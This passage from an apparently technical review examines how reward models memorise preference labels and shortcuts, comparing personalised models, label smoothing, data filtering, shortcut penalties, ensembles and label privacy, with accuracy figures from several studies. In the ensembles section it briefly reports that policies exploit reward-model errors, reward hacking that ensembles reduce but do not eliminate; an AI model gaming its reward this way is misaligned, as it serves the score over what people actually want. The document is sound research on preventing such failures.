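A personalised model can also overfit the examples of seen and unseen users equally, and comparing accuracy between the two groups would not detect this. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues tested two other methods that fit personal parameters. PAL scored 61.4% and LoRe 63.1% for unseen users, below the pooled model's 64.2%, and each method's score for seen users was almost the same. When Cai and colleagues removed the meta-learning step from their own method, accuracy fell from about 65% to 63.1% for both groups. They attribute this to overfitting to sparse feedback, which is plausible because both groups had only about three dialogues per person to learn from.

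Accuracy also does not show whether a model is overconfident. The pooled model that Lee and colleagues trained on Reddit TLDR, with 100 labels per seen user, ranked 59.5% of test pairs correctly but had a loss of 0.757. Giving both responses in every pair a probability of 50% would have produced a lower loss, 0.693, even though the model ranked pairs better than chance. If the model had instead given the response it preferred a probability of 59.5% in every pair, its loss would have been about 0.675. Such overconfidence would be expected if the model had fitted its training labels too closely. The personalised model had a loss of 0.686, only slightly below the 0.693 from constant 50% predictions.

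### Results from P-GenRM

Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 720 from PRISM, whom earlier researchers had selected as especially suitable for personalisation. The main results give one accuracy for each dataset, without separating seen from unseen users. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled model of the same size. When it averaged 16 sets of criteria for each user and also drew on eight similar users, its scores rose to 75.9% and 68.1%.

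When P-GenRM used only similar users' choices instead of the person's own, it scored 66.9% and 57.7%, worse than the pooled model on both datasets. It seems that people who are similar in general still differ on many particular comparisons.

They also varied the number of examples from each person on Chatbot Arena:

| Examples per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
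| 4 | 72.5% |

The pooled model reached 67.2% without any examples, so P-GenRM must have handled one or two examples badly, perhaps by inferring too much from a single choice. The rise of 13 points therefore doesn't measure the value of two more examples.

### How much is memorisation and how much is missing information

The available figures for PRISM allow rough estimates of each effect. Memorised facts about people account for at most about half a point of the accuracy difference between seen and unseen users. Memorised labels may account for the two points that Verhoeven and colleagues' models lost after the first epoch, though stopping training earlier can avoid much of that loss. In the studies by Cai and Lee, personalised models scored between 1.0 and 1.4 points higher than pooled ones for unseen users, so missing information lowers pooled models' accuracy by at least that much.

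Missing information could reduce accuracy far more in practice, because a few dialogues may reveal only a small part of what a person wants. In the invented case above, three examples recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy, but the people differed in only one way. Real preferences vary in many ways, and most of a person's examples will be irrelevant to the next question they ask.

Some errors come from neither source. The labellers agreed often enough that a pooled model could reach at least 72% accuracy on the Reddit summaries. The best pooled model in the table reaches 67.8%, so it hasn't fully learned even the preferences that people share.

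#### People with the lowest accuracy

Average accuracy could hide poor predictions for a minority, like the people who prefer short answers in the example. Cai and colleagues therefore report average accuracy for the users whose preferences are predicted least accurately. With their method, it was 37.9% for the worst tenth of unseen PRISM users, 43.9% for the worst fifth and 53.2% for the worst half. An accuracy below 50% seems to result from applying the majority's preferences to people who want the opposite.

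But small test sets would produce almost the same figures by chance. Lee and colleagues had about nine test pairs for each person in their version of PRISM. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 65% for everybody and each person has nine independent test pairs. The tenth of people with the lowest scores will then have an average accuracy of about 37%, the lowest fifth 42%, and the lowest half 53%. If the test sets of Cai and colleagues were similar in size, their figures are no evidence that true accuracy is lower for a minority of people.

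A minority may still exist, but it can't be identified from a few test pairs per person. Reddit TLDR is better suited to finding one, because each person has well over 1,000 test pairs. The researchers found that accuracy also dropped sharply for the worst-served users in that dataset, but they mention accuracy below chance only for PRISM.

### More people or more labels from each

After Cai and colleagues removed the least active users, PRISM had 1,287 people with an average of six dialogues each, while Reddit TLDR had 40 people with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. To imitate a realistic amount of feedback, they trained on only 100 or 150 pairs per seen user in Reddit TLDR.

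Personalisation helped unseen users slightly more on Reddit TLDR than on PRISM. The gain over a pooled model was 1.6 to 1.8 points on Reddit TLDR and 1.0 on PRISM in the study by Cai and colleagues, and 2.0 and 1.4 in the study by Lee and colleagues. The larger number of examples per person in Reddit TLDR probably helped, since one would expect tastes to differ less over summaries than over controversial conversations. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 5.8 points on Reddit TLDR, which is hard to compare with these because their pooled model was unusually weak. It scored 64.3% for unseen users, while Cai and colleagues' pooled model, trained on the same number of labels, scored 67.8%.

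If a developer can afford a fixed number of labels, a pooled model generally benefits from having more people. Suppose that m people give n labels each, and the aim is to estimate an average preference, such as how much people value brevity. The variance of the estimate is

τ²/m + σ²/(m · n)

Here τ² measures how much people differ from one another, and σ² measures how inconsistent each person is. If the total number of labels, m · n, is fixed, adding people shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. With few people, the model learns the average taste of that group instead of the population's.

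The 20 seen users in Reddit TLDR are few enough that their preferences may not represent the population's. If 30% of the population preferred short answers, there would be about a 5% chance that at least half of the 20 did, and the model could then learn the wrong rule for everyone else. If 2% of people had a rarer preference, there would be about a 67% chance that none of the 20 had it, whereas a group of 640 would almost certainly include several people who did.

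A personalised model also needs more than one label from each person. Suppose everyone judges one pair and 30% choose the short answer. This could mean that 30% of people always prefer short answers, or that everyone prefers them 30% of the time. A second label from each person would distinguish the two. In the first case, everyone would choose the same length twice, while in the second, 58% would.

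Beyond some point, more labels from the same people improve accuracy little. When Cai and colleagues used 150 pairs per seen user instead of 100, accuracy for unseen users on Reddit TLDR rose only from 69.6% to 69.8%. Xu and colleagues varied the number of labels from each new user, using simulated users whose preferences came from weighted human ratings. Increasing the labels from 10 to 50 raised accuracy from 65.5% to 66.0%.

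*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) directly tested how the number of raters in training affects accuracy. The researchers described each response by 13 features, such as its length and number of adverbs, so that they could control the number of raters and how much their preferences differed. Personalised accuracy improved with more raters, as their theory predicted. For a new user, 30 ranked examples were enough to adapt the model, and more examples helped only slightly. So few features may not capture real preferences, in which case a model would probably need more raters and more examples from each.

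### A different population

Unseen users in these studies come from the same dataset as the seen users, answered the same kind of questions, and judged replies from the same chat models. A harder test would be to train on one country's users and test on another's, or to hold out the entire second recruitment wave in Community Alignment.

Cai and colleagues applied Skywork V2 to unseen PRISM users without further training, and it scored 60.1%. A pooled model that used features from an existing reward model but was trained on other PRISM users scored 64.2%. On Reddit TLDR, with 100 pairs per seen user, the scores were 64.5% and 67.8%. Training on people from the same dataset therefore raised accuracy by roughly three to four points, considerably more than training on the same individuals did.

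Some of this advantage comes from what the model learned about the prompts, the chat models and the way the researchers collected the labels, rather than about the people. In PRISM, for example, it could have used the writing styles of the 21 chat models as a shortcut for predicting preferences.

Zhang and colleagues trained P-GenRM only on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, then tested it on LaMP-QA, a set of personal questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Six language models answered each question, and P-GenRM scored the answers using three items from the asker's history. The researchers compared its overall ranking of the six models with a ranking by three AI judges. The average correlation over three subject areas was 0.638 for P-GenRM, 0.524 for the language model it started from, and 0.619 for a much larger language model.

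This is weak evidence about new populations. With only six models to rank, the smallest possible change in the correlation is 0.057, if there are no ties. P-GenRM beat the larger model by that amount in two subject areas and lost by the same amount in the third. The users also weren't asked which answers they preferred, so a reward model could rank the six models well and still misjudge what each person wanted.

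## Methods for limiting harmful memorisation

An ideal method would remove the influence of wrong labels, preserve the influence of rare but sincere preferences, and weaken shortcuts such as rewarding longer responses. Most methods do only one or two of these. Few studies of these methods measure memorisation directly, so the evidence is mostly about accuracy on new preference pairs or the quality of a policy trained with the reward model.

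### Changing the labels

#### Fixed label smoothing

The ordinary loss gives the chosen response a target probability of 1, which no finite score gap can reach. Label smoothing lowers the target to 1 − ε, so that the loss becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(gap) − ε log σ(−gap)

The smoothed loss equals the ordinary loss plus ε times the reward gap, so smoothing adds a constant pull towards smaller gaps. With ε = 0.1, this pull cancels the ordinary loss's push towards larger gaps when the gap reaches ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the gap stops growing there.

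In the three-option example, where option 3 won its only comparison by luck, smoothing would limit option 3's false lead over option 1 to 2.2. A policy trained at λ = 1, starting with equal probabilities for all three options, would choose option 1, the best one, about 10% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the false lead was 5. But option 3 would still wrongly rank first, and smoothing would shrink the well-supported gap between options 1 and 2 from 1.0 to about 0.78.

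Label smoothing treats sincere minority choices and mistakes the same way, and the model still fits both, but less confidently. Smoothing also doesn't remove shortcuts, because each label still favours the same response.

The reported gains in accuracy from smoothing are small. *GRAM* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which is a language model that outputs its preference as text. Its accuracy on two test sets was 68.4% and 82.1% without smoothing, 69.1% and 82.5% with ordinary smoothing, and 70.6% and 83.6% with a variant designed for the model. The main expected benefit of smoothing is less extreme confidence, which accuracy does not measure.

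#### Iterative data smoothing

Instead of softening every label equally, Zhu and colleagues soften each one according to the reward model's own prediction. Their method, iterative data smoothing, repeats two steps:

1. Train the reward model for an epoch on the current labels.
2. Replace each label y with (1 − β) · y + β · σ(gap), a mixture of the old label and the model's new prediction.

In their experiments with neural networks, β was 0.7. Suppose a person chose the reply "healing takes time", and after one epoch the model gives that choice a probability of 0.69. The label falls from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.78. The push on the gap equals the label minus the prediction, so it falls from 0.31 to 0.09. The table compares this with a choice to which the model gives a low probability.

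| | Expected choice | Surprising choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability after one epoch | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Label after the update | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Push with the original label | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Push with the updated label | 0.09 | 0.21 |

After one update, the surprising label is almost a tie. If the next epoch raises the model's probability for that choice only to 0.35, the following update lowers the label to 0.40, which favours the reply the person rejected. This corrects the label if the person clicked the wrong button, but it also erases a sincere preference that few others share.

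Each update removes 70% of the difference between the label and the prediction. If no other pair changed the prediction, a label's pushes would total at most 1.4 times its push in the first epoch. The method therefore works much like early stopping applied to each pair separately.

Updating the labels leaves a shortcut roughly as strong as it was. In the earlier example, the longer reply won 65 of 100 pairs, and storing the exceptions inflated the model's prediction for new pairs from 65% to 74%. If the model predicts 65% when the labels are updated, the average updated label still gives the longer reply a 65% chance of winning. The updated labels push the model less, so it is less likely to store the exceptions one by one. This should reduce the inflation, but the length bonus remains.

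Zhu and colleagues report that with their method, the loss on test pairs kept falling until training converged, while ordinary training overfitted. This held in their simulations and for all three sizes of neural network on HH-RLHF, where another reward model had generated the labels. On the Reddit summaries, the two methods differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the resulting policies differed significantly in true reward.

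Some of the steady improvement may instead come from returning to the saved version of the model with the lowest validation loss after each epoch, which leaves the model little opportunity to get worse, whatever its labels. The researchers found this helpful because a round of bad labels could damage the model.

Their theory also doesn't fully match the method. They prove that training can only settle where all rewards are equal, so the method would work only if training stopped before then. But the proof uses one shared label for the comparisons an option won and those it lost, whereas the algorithm updates a separate label for each comparison. With separate labels, training can settle wherever every label matches the model's prediction. The method therefore doesn't necessarily erase what the model has learned, but it can make an early mistake permanent.

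Another version keeps the original labels and multiplies each pair's loss by max(2c − 1, 0), where c starts at 1 and moves towards the model's prediction in the same way. After one update, the surprising choice in the table would have a weight of 0.02. This version has better theoretical guarantees, but it performed worse and overfitted in preliminary experiments.

#### Cohere's two-stage recipe

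Cohere trained its reward model in two stages and chose the labels according to the quality of the data. In the first stage, an ensemble of reward models relabelled the lower-quality pairs. In the second, the labels for the higher-quality pairs came from the strength of human preferences, from ensembles, or from fixed targets of 0.999 for gold-standard pairs and 0.5 for gold-standard ties.

A target of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of 6.9 between the two replies' scores, so it hardly limits the model's confidence. Training on ties may help more. If two equally good replies differ in length, a target of 0.5 penalises any difference in their scores and so trains the model to ignore length. An ordinary label can't do this because it always marks one reply as better.

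If an ensemble's label contradicted the human annotation, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage. This protects the final stage from many labelling mistakes, but the relabelling may also replace a sincere minority choice with the majority's. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench. Cohere doesn't report how the model would have scored with ordinary labels, so how much the targets contributed is unknown.

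### Choosing and ordering the data

#### Filtering by score gap

Wang and colleagues left out pairs that their reward models ranked against the label. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) filtered pairs by the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, regardless of which response scored higher. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to score the same pairs. They then kept the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a new reward model on those, and trained a policy against it.

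GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the human-chosen responses for 512 test prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer. For the subsets, the table gives the best result among several sizes.

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
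| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |

Picking the best size flatters both kinds of subset, but the filtered ones still beat the random ones by 6 to 9 points.

However, the filtered reward models were not noticeably better at predicting human choices. For Llama 2, accuracy on the test pairs was similar for all the subsets, but "calibrated accuracy", the accuracy implied by the model's score gaps, increased. If only the implied accuracy rises, the model has become more confident without becoming more accurate. Wider gaps have the same effect on a policy as a weaker penalty, so the higher win rates may partly come from policies that moved further from their starting point.

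The theoretical argument for the filter is also incomplete. Lin and colleagues calculate the expected squared error from using one label instead of many people's labels:

error = [Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] · E(gap²)

Here p is the probability that people prefer the chosen response. Keeping pairs with large gaps should raise p and shrink the expression in brackets, but it increases E(gap²). For Llama 2, the reported figures imply that the average squared gap rose from about 2.8 to 4.5.

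#### Whether this contradicts the memorisation findings

Training only on pairs with large gaps does not necessarily conflict with Verhoeven and colleagues' worry that reward models already memorise strong preferences too much. Verhoeven and colleagues used the strength of people's preferences, while Lin and colleagues used the scores of a model that had trained on the pairs. Lin and colleagues' filter mainly removes pairs that the model scores almost equally. It keeps a wrong label that the model has memorised with a gap of 3, as well as one that the model contradicts with a gap of −3.

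Many of the removed labels may have been of little use. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 83% of pairs in the fifth of the data with the largest gaps, but on fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest.

Training can push a reward model's scores for the two responses in a pair too far apart, even when the pair's label is reliable. A developer could therefore keep such pairs and use label smoothing to limit the gap.

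Verhoeven and colleagues want reward models to memorise difficult pairs, but the filter discards many of them. Lin and colleagues found that performance fell when they kept less than 50–60% of the data, and suggest that the reward model had learned an overly simple preference. This gives some support to Verhoeven and colleagues, although OpenLLaMA did best with only 40% of the pairs. A direct test would measure CM in PRISM with and without the filter.

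The filter could also strengthen a shortcut. If the initial model scores longer replies higher, pairs whose replies differ greatly in length will tend to have large gaps and pass the filter. Lin and colleagues tested their reward models for sycophancy and other undesirable traits, but not for a preference for length. The results fluctuated, but the filtered models were somewhat better overall.

#### Correcting labels

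Correcting a label is riskier than filtering it out, because wrongly reversing a sincere preference teaches the model the opposite of what the person wanted, while wrongly removing it only loses the example. But correcting a real mistake recovers a usable comparison, which matters most for questions with few other examples. A target of 0.5 would be a compromise when a developer doubts a label but has no good reason to reverse it.

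#### Ordering by difficulty

In curriculum learning, a model trains on easy examples before difficult ones. Several studies have found this effective for reward models and RLHF. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the memorisation of strong preferences might explain why, but they didn't test this explanation.

Training on easy pairs before difficult ones may cause problems. Once the easy pairs have taught the model a general rule, it will tend to score the preferred response in an exception below the rejected one. If the gap is −1, the loss gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.73, compared with 0.5 in a model that has learned nothing. The exceptions also come last, so little training follows to dilute their effect. Since a difficult pair may be mislabelled, the curriculum could end with the most doubtful labels in the dataset.

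Cohere's recipe puts the doubtful data in the first stage of training and the most reliable data in the second, so the second stage can correct some of what the model stored in the first. Sorting by reliability seems safer than sorting by difficulty when many labels are wrong. If most labels on difficult examples are right, training on those examples last could help the model learn subtle distinctions.

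### Changing the model or its loss

#### Early stopping and caution about rare cases

Stopping after about one epoch is the simplest protection. It limits memorisation of both labelling mistakes and sincere exceptions, because the model must train on these pairs repeatedly to learn labels that few other pairs support. It mostly fails to prevent shortcuts, which thousands of pairs reinforce during the first epoch. A fixed limit of one epoch can also be too strict. Malik and colleagues list the 18 best reward models for different combinations of base model and training data, and eight of them were trained for two epochs.

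Zhu and colleagues also tested a method that lowers the reward of options with few comparisons, where the estimate is least certain. In their simulations, it overfitted as ordinary training did. They think this may be because the rewards had no upper limit. In the three-option example, a finite deduction can't offset a false reward that keeps growing. Such a deduction would also lower the reward of any unusual kind of reply, including one that a minority wants.

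#### Penalising shortcuts

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the weight of pairs whose score gap depends on surface features. Before training, they use simple rules to rewrite each chosen response with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone, while keeping its content. During training, they measure how much the rewriting changes the gap. The pair's weight in the loss is

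weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where the sensitivity is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty if the model now prefers the rejected response. If rewriting the chosen response lowers the gap from 2.0 to 1.6, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6.

In the example where the longer reply won 65 of 100 pairs, suppose this method halved the weight of those 65 pairs and left the other 35 unchanged. The weighted totals would then be 32.5 and 35, and the bonus for length would drop from 0.62 to about −0.07. The method could therefore nearly remove this shortcut without reversing any labels.

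Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-based reward models on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard section contains pairs where surface features tend to mislead.

| Test | 4 billion parameters: ordinary → *DynaCF* | 8 billion parameters: ordinary → *DynaCF* |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3% → 91.1% | 90.3% → 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3% → 50.0% | 49.8% → 54.4% |
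| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% → 73.1% | 72.2% → 74.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 → 66.1 | 67.9 → 68.0 |

The smaller model had got most of the hard pairs wrong, and the new method raised its accuracy only to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

The weights must be recalculated as the model changes during training. When they were calculated only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. Before training, the model has not yet learned which shortcuts to rely on, so weights calculated then can suppress useful pairs.

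This method should reduce the influence of annotators who chose a reply for its length or formatting, but it doesn't address random mistakes. It may also give less weight to annotators who sincerely care about style. For example, if someone chose a reply for its warm tone, neutralising the tone removes what they liked. The rules rewrite only chosen responses, so a person who prefers brief, plain replies is less likely to lose influence.

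#### Ensembles

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces errors that differ between them but doesn't remove errors they share. Suppose five reward models all train on the mislabelled pair with the hymn, and each adds a false bonus of 3 to replies that name hymns. The average bonus is still 3. If only one of the five trains on that pair, the average falls to 0.6. At λ = 1, the false bonus would then multiply the odds of such replies by 1.8 instead of 20.

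Giving each model different data should therefore limit memorised labels better than changing only the random seed, as Coste and colleagues did, but each model then learns its general rules from fewer pairs. Using the lowest of the five models' scores would remove the false bonus completely, but it would also remove a justified bonus that only one model had learned from a small group of users.

Even a good ensemble of reward models leaves some errors for a policy to exploit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

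### Protecting only the label

Label privacy is meant to hide which response a person chose, but not the prompt or the responses themselves. The simplest method is randomised response, which reverses some labels at random before training. Even if the model memorises every label it receives, an attacker can't be sure that a stored label is the person's real choice.

Randomised response keeps each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise reverses it. Here ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the ε in label smoothing. The last column gives an estimate of how many more labels a developer would need to measure a nearly even preference as precisely as without the reversals.

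| Privacy parameter ε | Share of labels reversed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 times as many |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 times as many |
| 3 | 5% | 1.2 times as many |

At ε = 1, an attacker who recovers the stored label but knows nothing else about the person would be right 73% of the time. The protection is much weaker for a person who contributes many labels, because the random reversals tend to cancel out. Over 41 pairs, an attacker could still discover that someone usually prefers secular replies.

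An experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of how much this noise reduces accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about nine points when half of the training labels were random. If those labels were coin flips, about a quarter of all labels were wrong, which is close to the noise at ε = 1.

More data can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, of which 33.6% differed from the noise-free label. The scaling trend from the noise-free experiments persisted, though the results fitted it slightly less closely. The paper hypothesises that more samples are needed to average out the noise. But Bradley-Terry noise mostly affects close comparisons, where mistakes matter less, whereas randomised response reverses clear preferences as often as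 weak ones.

Privacy noise adds wrong labels to the reward model's training data, which gives the model more to memorise. It also makes rare preferences harder to learn, because the noise averages out less across a small group's few labels. The noise doesn't systematically favour or oppose shortcuts.

### Detecting memorisation with new users, models and prompts

Holding out whole users doesn't reveal every shortcut, because new users in PRISM still judge replies from the same 21 chat models. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend also holding out particular user groups or response models.

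Holding out response models removes a lot of training data. If all 21 models appeared equally often in PRISM's first turns, reserving five of them would remove about 43% of the first-turn pairs. Only 5% of all first-turn pairs would compare two unseen models, and the other 38% would compare an unseen model with a familiar one. A developer could then compare accuracy for new users on familiar and unfamiliar models. A large difference would suggest that the reward model relies on style, if the two sets of comparisons are otherwise equally difficult.

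#### New prompts in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unpublished real conversations. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench, whose prompts were neither new nor human-written.

Much of the drop probably comes from the change in format. On RewardBench, a model chooses between two responses, while on most of RewardBench 2 it picks the best of four. If a model ranks the correct answer above one wrong answer 93.8% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it will rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones 0.938³, or 82.5%, of the time. The table applies this calculation to three models whose scores Liu and colleagues list.

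| Reward model | RewardBench | Expected with four responses | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 82.5 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 80.2 | 73.9 |

By this calculation, the format explains about two-thirds of the drop, and harder tasks and new prompts together explain the remaining six or seven points. The format would explain less if the comparisons are not independent, and they probably aren't, because a model that misjudges the correct answer may rank it below several wrong ones.

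RewardBench 2 also tests for arbitrary confidence, using questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with smaller differences among the correct answers than between correct and wrong ones. A model that has memorised someone's choice of "red" over "green" might fail this test even if its accuracy on ordinary pairs is high.

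#### Overlap between training data and benchmarks

A reward model could also score well because its training data contains the benchmark's prompts or responses. Verhoeven and colleagues cite RewardBench 2 as evidence that scores fall when researchers filter out prompts similar to those in the training data. But Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2's prompts for overlap with 20 evaluations of chat models, not with preference training sets. The difference in scores between the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 therefore can't show how much overlap raised the older scores.

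Malik and colleagues report a more indirect warning sign. Scores on the two benchmarks were less correlated for other developers' reward models than for the team's own models. They see this as a possible sign of "metric capture", where developers tune their models to the older benchmark. Such tuning doesn't require shared prompts. The correlation may also be weaker simply because the other developers' models are more varied.

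Researchers could measure the effect of overlap by searching the preference data for close copies of benchmark items, then training reward models with and without those copies. If removing the copies lowers accuracy more on the copied items than on the rest of the benchmark, that would be good evidence of memorisation.

### Why surprising labels are hard to discount safely

Methods that discount labels because a model assigns them low probability particularly risk discounting the preferences of minorities. Suppose 80% of people prefer long answers, 20% prefer short ones, and everyone picks the wrong reply by mistake 10% of the time. Mistakes by the majority make up 8% of all labels, and sincere choices by the minority make up 18%. A model that has learned only the majority's preference would assign low probability to both. If developers removed all these labels, they would lose more than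 two sincere choices for every mistake removed, and they would still miss the 2% of labels where someone in the minority chose a long answer by mistake.

Cleaning the validation data in the same way would hide the damage. Every remaining label would favour the long answer, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score 100%.

Knowing who gave each label can help separate the two cases. With ten labels from each person, someone in the majority would choose the short answer about once, and someone in the minority about nine times. A filter could then discount isolated surprising labels and keep consistent ones. But this works only if a person's pairs test the same preference repeatedly. In PRISM, each person's pairs are spread over many topics and qualities, so many surprising labels would have few comparable labels from the same person.

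Developers could instead ask people to judge the surprising pairs again. In the example, about 95% of the surprising choices that people repeat would be sincere if mistakes are independent. Real annotators are less consistent than this, and repeating a question doesn't reveal that someone misunderstood it. Also asking for a reason, as Community Alignment often did, could reveal some of those misunderstandings.
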